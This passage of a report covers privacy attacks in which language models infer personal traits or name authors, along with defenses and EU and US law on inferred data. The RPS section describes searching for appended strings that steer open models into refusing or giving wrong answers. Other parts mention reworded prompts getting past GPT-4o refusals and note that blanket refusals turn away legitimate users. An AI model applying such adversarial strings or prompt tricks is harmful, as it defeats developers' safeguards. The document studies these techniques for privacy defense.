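Differential privacy offers what the loop can't, a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn, however capable. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) notes that this limit doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. To apply it to writing, a program adds randomness as it rewrites a text. In the strictest version, the program must satisfy the following condition for every pair of possible texts *x* and *x*′ and every possible output *y*:

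P(*y* | *x*) ≤ e^ε × P(*y* | *x*′)

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any output can be for one original text than for another. At ε = 0, each output has the same probability whatever the person wrote, so it reveals nothing about the text.

That is also why strong settings destroy meaning. The condition applies to every pair of texts, including a complaint about a boiler and a recipe for bread. If both must produce almost the same outputs with almost the same probabilities, a reader can't tell from the output which one the person wrote.

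The formula shows how severe the conflict is. Suppose a reader wants to know which of 1,000 equally likely messages a person wrote, and an attacker wants to know whether the person is a man or a woman, starting from even odds. The table shows the highest certainty each can reach under the guarantee.

| ε | Reader identifies the message | Attacker identifies the gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 52% |
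| 1 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 5 | 13% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 96% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the attacker's certainty can't exceed 73%, but the message is practically unrecoverable. At ε = 10, the reader may be able to recover the message, but the guarantee no longer gives any useful protection for gender. An actual attacker might learn much less than the limit allows, but that extra protection depends on the attacker being weak and isn't guaranteed. The guarantee also weakens with each message because the values of ε add up, so ten messages protected at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10.

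Duan and colleagues tested DP-BART+, a program of this kind built on a small, older language model. It reduced the share of traits that an attacker could infer from 44% to 27%, but its rewrites scored 2.7 out of 10 for keeping the meaning, and more than 98% of them contained invented information. The researchers' own method, which offers no guarantee, did better on both privacy and meaning against the same attacker. A newer model might write more fluent text under the same guarantee, but the limits in the table would still apply. Weaker versions of the guarantee, which protect only against small changes to a text, can keep more of the meaning.

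### Hiding from a model that knows the writer

A person who wants to stay anonymous may care more about hiding their name than their age. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon produce two rewrites of each text, meant to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content and meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors, and the table gives their average accuracy over the two versions.

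| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both, similar results | 41% | 15% |
| Public journal reviews | Both, similar results | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The large drop for private reviews is based on six people's writing, so it may not hold for other reviewers. On Reddit, Opus 5.5 could still name about six in ten of the users it had named before. Papers were the hardest to disguise, probably because the rewritten text still describes the same methods and datasets and cites the same earlier work.

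Rewriting helped least with authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. Of 34 stories by these authors, the model named the author of 32 before rewriting and of 27.5 on average afterwards. A likely reason is that the model has also learned these authors' subjects and opinions, so it can identify them without relying on style.

Suppose the odds against a particular author are 10,000 to 1 before a model reads the text. If the author is a famous novelist, the plot and themes alone might multiply the odds in favor by 100,000, bringing them to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Rewriting the prose leaves that evidence in place, so the probability doesn't change. For a less familiar writer, the themes might contribute a factor of 1,000 and the prose a factor of 100, which together give the same 91%. Rewriting the prose then removes the factor of 100, and the probability falls to about 9%.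 To stay anonymous, the novelist would have to write about different things, which is a much greater sacrifice than changing style.

These results probably understate the current risk, because the paraphrasing test did not include Fable 5.2, which is better at naming authors than either model in the table.

### Text that stops or misleads the model

Yan and colleagues' defense, TRACE-RPS, tries to prevent the attacking model from answering at all. Its two parts work separately or together.

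TRACE is a more precise version of the rewriting loop. A small Llama model processes the text along with a question about the writer, and TRACE records which words the model gives the most weight before it answers. A second model generates a step-by-step explanation of how someone could infer the trait. The editor uses both the word list and the explanation to rewrite the text. When GPT-3.5 was the editor, GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring traits from invented comments fell from 71% to 28% with TRACE and to 39% with the original loop. When GPT-4o was the editor, the two methods did about equally well on these comments, though TRACE did better on a second set.

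RPS leaves the text unchanged and appends a short string chosen to make a model refuse to profile the writer. To find the string, the program starts with a phrase, repeatedly swaps a few tokens for random ones, and keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Then it searches for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize". The program needs the probabilities that the model assigns to these words, so the team could run the search only on open-weight models.

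On those models, RPS reduced the attacker's accuracy from 50–57% to less than 7% on one set of invented comments, and adding TRACE reduced it to below 3%. These figures count a refusal as a failed attack. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the attacker still succeeds about 13% to 14% of the time against the combined defense.

Some models give an answer even after they start to refuse. One of these is Qwen2.5. A string that leads it to the wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, cut its accuracy from 58% to 10%. But when there are only two options, an attacker who recognizes the trick could reverse the answer and usually be right.

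#### Does it work on other models?

A string made for one open model often worked on another. Yan and colleagues also made one string for three Llama models and tested it on two newer Llama models not used in the search. Accuracy fell from 33% to 7% on one and from 54% to zero on the other. However, these models are closely related, and they did not report whether the strings work on GPT-4o or Gemini. This matters because someone who posts a protected comment can't control which model an attacker will use.

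An attacker can also remove the string. When the team had GPT-4o clean up suspicious text first, the attack's accuracy rose from 2% to 24% on one Llama model and from 0% to 34% on another. Cutting off the last few characters raised it to 27% on the first model but had almost no effect on the second. The defense therefore works best against someone who profiles thousands of people automatically and never checks the texts. Its developers report that the protected text is 98% similar in meaning to the original, but that score doesn't measure how a reader would react to a strange string at the end of every comment.

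### When the model refuses

A model's developer can train it to refuse to profile or identify people, which protects even writers who take no precautions. Models rarely refuse to name an author, though. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but for fewer than 2% of the texts. Fable 5.2 gave no name for 6.9% of texts overall, mostly because it concluded that the author was anonymous. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of accusing the wrong person.

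The same model can refuse more often in one product than in another. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments in Claude Code, but for only 14 of the same comments through the API. Developers can evidently make refusals more common. Desai and colleagues informed Anthropic and OpenAI of their findings before publication.

More refusals would stop some casual attempts, such as a manager pasting in an anonymous complaint to find out who wrote it. But the model may still have inferred the author, and a different prompt might draw out the name. Simple changes to the prompt got GPT-4o to answer questions about speakers' voices that it had refused. Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model to comply.

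A refusal also does not stop a model from acting on what it has inferred. A chatbot that declines to state a user's gender may still use its guess to recommend books or holidays. Developers who want to prevent this have to test how the model treats different users.

Refusals also turn away people with legitimate reasons to ask. A teacher might want to know whether two essays have the same author, or a blogger whether an unsigned post is recognizable. A model that refuses every question about authorship can't help them, and it usually can't verify who is asking.

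### Sending less in the first place

The most dependable protection is to keep the data from ever reaching the observer. If a language model runs entirely on the user's own device, no chat company receives the messages, the hours of use or the internet address. The drawback is lower quality, because models small enough for a laptop or phone are less capable than the ones that companies run in data centers.

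As a compromise, users can run a local model only to clean up messages before sending them to a stronger one. Duan and colleagues' models need only about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory. GRASP's model costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o, but a full round took 13.8 seconds on the team's hardware, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the online systems. Five rounds would take more than a minute, which is tolerable for a forum post but too slow for a conversation.

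Cleaning a chat message can remove information needed for a useful answer. The pregnant woman in Dundee needs to tell the model she is pregnant, but a program protecting her health information would remove that fact. A program that is good at finding clues about people can also be misused to profile them, a risk that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge for their own model.

Companies can give the chat model less information about the user without changing the user's message. A programming tool rarely needs the user's email address to fix a bug, so it could leave the address out of the context until a task requires it. A service could provide the local time only when a request depends on it, or provide the user's region instead of their town. It could also keep memories from one project out of another. These measures don't hide clues in the writing, but they avoid giving the model the user's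 name directly.

The same principle applies to data other than text. A company can delete voice recordings after transcribing them, or disguise the voice if it needs to keep the audio. It can also avoid recording keystroke timings and pad its replies to hinder eavesdroppers. Each measure has a drawback, such as extra traffic or less information for detecting bots. The drawback of leaving out an email address is very small, as the user may just have to type it when a letter needs one.

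## What do law and company rules say about inferred traits?

Technical defenses limit what an observer can infer, but once a company has made an inference, its users depend on the law and the company's own rules for protection. The main legal question is whether a guess about a person counts as that person's data, even if it is wrong. It generally does in the European Union, while in the United States the answer depends on the state and the type of company.

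### Guesses as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interprets this definition broadly and confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that it includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. For example, an examiner's comments on an exam are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner.

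By the same reasoning, a note in a user's account that they probably work nights is personal data. The case didn't involve an AI model, but the definition doesn't depend on who or what made the assessment. A wrong guess is personal data too. The GDPR lets people demand the correction of inaccurate data about them, which would be pointless if the law didn't cover inaccurate data. A guess may be hard to correct, though, because it's easier for a user to prove that "User is 16" is false than that "probably under 18" was a bad estimate.

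A company can delete a line from a memory file, but it can't easily remove an association that a model learned in training. Dimitri Staufer and Kirsten Morehouse had GPT-4o guess traits of 303 EU residents from their names alone, and the participants judged 45% of its top guesses correct (PPC Land, 2026). Staufer and Morehouse argue that an answer a model consistently gives about a named person is personal data, whether or not it is true. Of the participants, 72% wanted such data erased or corrected.

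### Sensitive traits that nobody stated

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company may not process this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Age, gender, income and country of residence aren't on the list, so several of the traits that models infer most accurately get no extra protection.

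The CJEU has ruled several times on data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly.

| Year | Data | Possible inference | Special category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The name of an official's spouse or partner | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| 2023 | Visits to websites and apps, linked to a Facebook account | Health or religion, for example | Yes, if the data reveal such a trait |
| 2024 | Orders for medicines from an online pharmacy | Health | Yes |
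| 2026 | An athlete's ban for doping | Health | Usually not |

Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* explains that the 2022 case concerned declarations of interests on a Lithuanian ethics commission's website. The CJEU went further in its 2023 ruling on Meta, holding that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The information can also be about someone other than the user. The ban does not cover data that people have "manifestly made public", but only if they clearly chose to make it available to everyone. Typing something into a private chat would hardly meet that condition.

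In *NADA Austria and Others* (July 2026), the CJEU set a limit on what counts as health data. The case concerned athletes whose names and bans appeared on Austrian anti-doping websites. The court repeated that data count as health data if someone could work out a person's health from them by "collation or deduction". But a doping ban alone doesn't normally allow this, and even the name of the banned substance is generally not enough. The name can be enough when combined with other information, for example that the athlete took the substance because of a particular illness.

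Language models make this test hard to apply. If data is special-category whenever a capable model could guess a sensitive trait from it, nearly every long chat history qualifies. The 2026 ruling suggests a narrower reading, in which the particular data must support the conclusion. Under that reading, a series of questions about fasting during Ramadan would probably qualify, but slang that makes one religion slightly more likely probably would not. None of the four rulings specifies how probable the inference must be.

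### When is a chat log anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company has good reason to claim that the chat logs it shares are anonymous. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, data are anonymous if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

Under *EDPS v SRB*, the same data can be personal data for one holder but not for another. An EU agency had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, and passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to the CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), such comments may not be personal data for Deloitte if it can't find out who wrote them. But the agency could identify the writers, so it had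 to tell them in advance that Deloitte would receive their comments.

The court disregards an insignificant risk of identification, such as when identifying someone would take disproportionate time, money and labor. Cheap AI agents reduce all three. Lermen and colleagues' agent named most of its Hacker News users for a few dollars each, which is hardly disproportionate, but d'Entremont and colleagues, who used Google searches, needed far more labor for each correct match. The same redaction could therefore leave one dataset personal and another anonymous. A log that was anonymous in 2023 may also have since become personal data, because the test takes account of new technology.

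Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data is personal if it relates to someone who can be identified. Inferred traits matter under this test only when enough of them combine to single out one person. Zaman and Garimella conclude from their results that removing explicit identifiers doesn't make chat logs "non-personal", but the results alone don't establish this, because a reader who infers that an unnamed writer is a Nigerian woman still doesn't know who she is. EU guidance from 2014 was stricter, since its test also covered whether someone could infer a person's attributes from the data.

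### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person from it. An earlier draft went further and would have limited the special categories of personal data to data that "directly reveals" a trait, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. A religion inferred from browsing would then have lost the protection still given to a statement such as "I am Muslim". The Commission dropped this limit before publishing the proposal.

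The EDPB and EDPS (2026), two EU data protection bodies, urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition of personal data. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they decided to keep the existing definition but would allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with safeguards. The privacy campaign group noyb objects to "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026). In late October the European Parliament had not settled its position, and the existing GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

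### Voices, faces and typing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for systems that infer traits from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behavior, such as their face, voice or gait. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned using such data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. Age and gender aren't on this list, so a voice assistant may still guess that a speaker is an older woman. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

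Neither ban generally covers inference from text. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban on inferring emotion applies to how someone types, because typing rhythm is biometric data, but not to what they write. It therefore stops an employer from using software to look for stress in staff keystrokes but not for anger in their emails, although the GDPR still applies to the emails.

Where these bans don't apply, many systems that infer emotions or sensitive traits from biometric data count as high-risk and will have to meet further requirements. These were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems, and August 2, 2028 for those built into other products (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new timetable on May 7, 2026 (Legance,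 *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Parliament has adopted the amendments by 423 votes to 57 (Digital Policy Alert, *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*).

### The United States

The main federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It generally doesn't cover a chat service that people use on their own. Under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" method, an organization can treat records as de-identified if it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, email addresses and most dates, and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The list doesn't explicitly include writing style or unusual life events. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

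Some states go further. California's privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of a consumer. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences, even those the company generated itself, though the company needn't reveal its algorithm. California also has a stricter test for de-identified data than Safe Harbor. Data passes only if it can't reasonably be used to infer information about a particular consumer. Since January 2026, state regulations have required many businesses to assess the risks before they process sensitive personal information.

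Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) deals most directly with inferred health data. It covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning, and it counts inferring data as collecting it. For example, the state attorney general's guidance says that a "pregnancy prediction score" a shop calculates from a customer's purchases is health data, even though the purchases themselves are not.

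The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their users about privacy. In 2021 it settled with Flo Health over allegations that the company had shared health data from its period-tracking app, including data about pregnancies, with Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they use and share what people tell the chatbots. The order began an inquiry and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

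### Advertising and company policies

Companies can also use what people tell a chatbot to select ads, a practice that Monteiro and colleagues cite as one reason to worry about inferences. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said it matched them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It also said that advertisers would get total views and clicks but not the chats, that users could turn personalization off, and that no ads would appear near topics such as health or politics.

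On December 16, 2025, Meta began using conversations with its AI assistant to select posts and ads on its other services, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may then see hiking groups and ads for boots. The company said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to select ads. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads.

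The ad exclusions at OpenAI and Meta depend on the topic of a conversation, but a sensitive inference can come from harmless topics. For example, questions about baby names, larger cars and second-hand cots together suggest a pregnancy, even though none of them is about health. To prevent ads based on that inference, a company would have to filter out sensitive conclusions as well as sensitive topics.

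Providers also restrict what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit classifying people by their personal traits, including profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Anthropic's policy forbids using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The models don't reliably enforce such rules, since they rarely refuse to identify the author of a text. The policies also don't stop a provider from profiling its own users, as OpenAI does when it predicts their ages.

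### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that data protection law pays too much attention to the data companies collect and too little to what they infer from it. They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which are those that are hard to verify, that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and that influence important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

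Suppose a bank infers an applicant's education from a conversation with its chatbot and uses that inference to decide on a loan. Under the proposal, the bank would first have to show that the method works. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results suggest that it probably couldn't if the method relied on only one conversation.

Companies can object that such explanations would expose trade secrets. Another objection is that the new right is unnecessary because the GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, and the CJEU has extended the protection of inferences since 2019. But those rulings don't include the proposal's central requirement, that a company show a method is reliable before using it. A harder problem is that testing reliability requires more personal data. To find out whether a method misclassifies women or older people, a company needs to know the true gender and age of many users.

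The proposal also assumes that a company makes a distinct inference and can examine it. This holds for age prediction and advertising profiles, but a chat model may infer a trait and use it within a single answer without leaving any record. A company could test how its model treats different groups of users, but it couldn't justify each inference in advance.

### A pregnancy that nobody mentions

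Suppose a woman asks a chat service whether brie is safe to eat, which painkillers she should avoid, and how early to tell her employer about a long leave. Neither she nor the service mentions pregnancy, but the model infers that she is pregnant. The table shows how the rules probably apply to four things the service might then do.

| Use of the inference | EU | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her about brie and stores nothing | Unclear, since she has not explicitly consented | Allowed, as far as the answer requires it |
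| Saves "may be pregnant" to its memory | Needs explicit consent | Needs consent, unless a service she requested requires it |
| Shows her ads for prams | Needs explicit consent | Needs consent |
| Gives researchers her chats without her name | Depends on whether anyone could reasonably identify her | Allowed if nobody could reasonably link them to her and the recipients agree not to try |

In the EU, the three questions together would probably count as health data, because a reader could deduce the pregnancy from them. This would be so even though the service never mentioned the pregnancy and hadn't set out to detect one. It would also be so if the guess were wrong because she was asking for her sister, since the 2023 ruling covers incorrect information and information about other people.

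The first row is a difficult case under the GDPR, which has no general exception for health data that a company needs to provide a service. Read strictly, the GDPR would require explicit consent even for a useful warning about cheese. HIPAA wouldn't apply because the service isn't a healthcare provider, and the AI Act's biometric rules wouldn't apply because it used only text.

When a service doesn't tell a user it has guessed she is pregnant, the law mainly becomes harder to enforce. If the service stored the guess, she could ask for a copy under the GDPR or, if she lived there, under California or Washington law. If the guess existed only in the model's activations while it wrote the answer, the service would have no record to give her. If she later saw an ad for prams, she couldn't tell from it whether the service had inferred her pregnancy or had shown the same ad to everyone.
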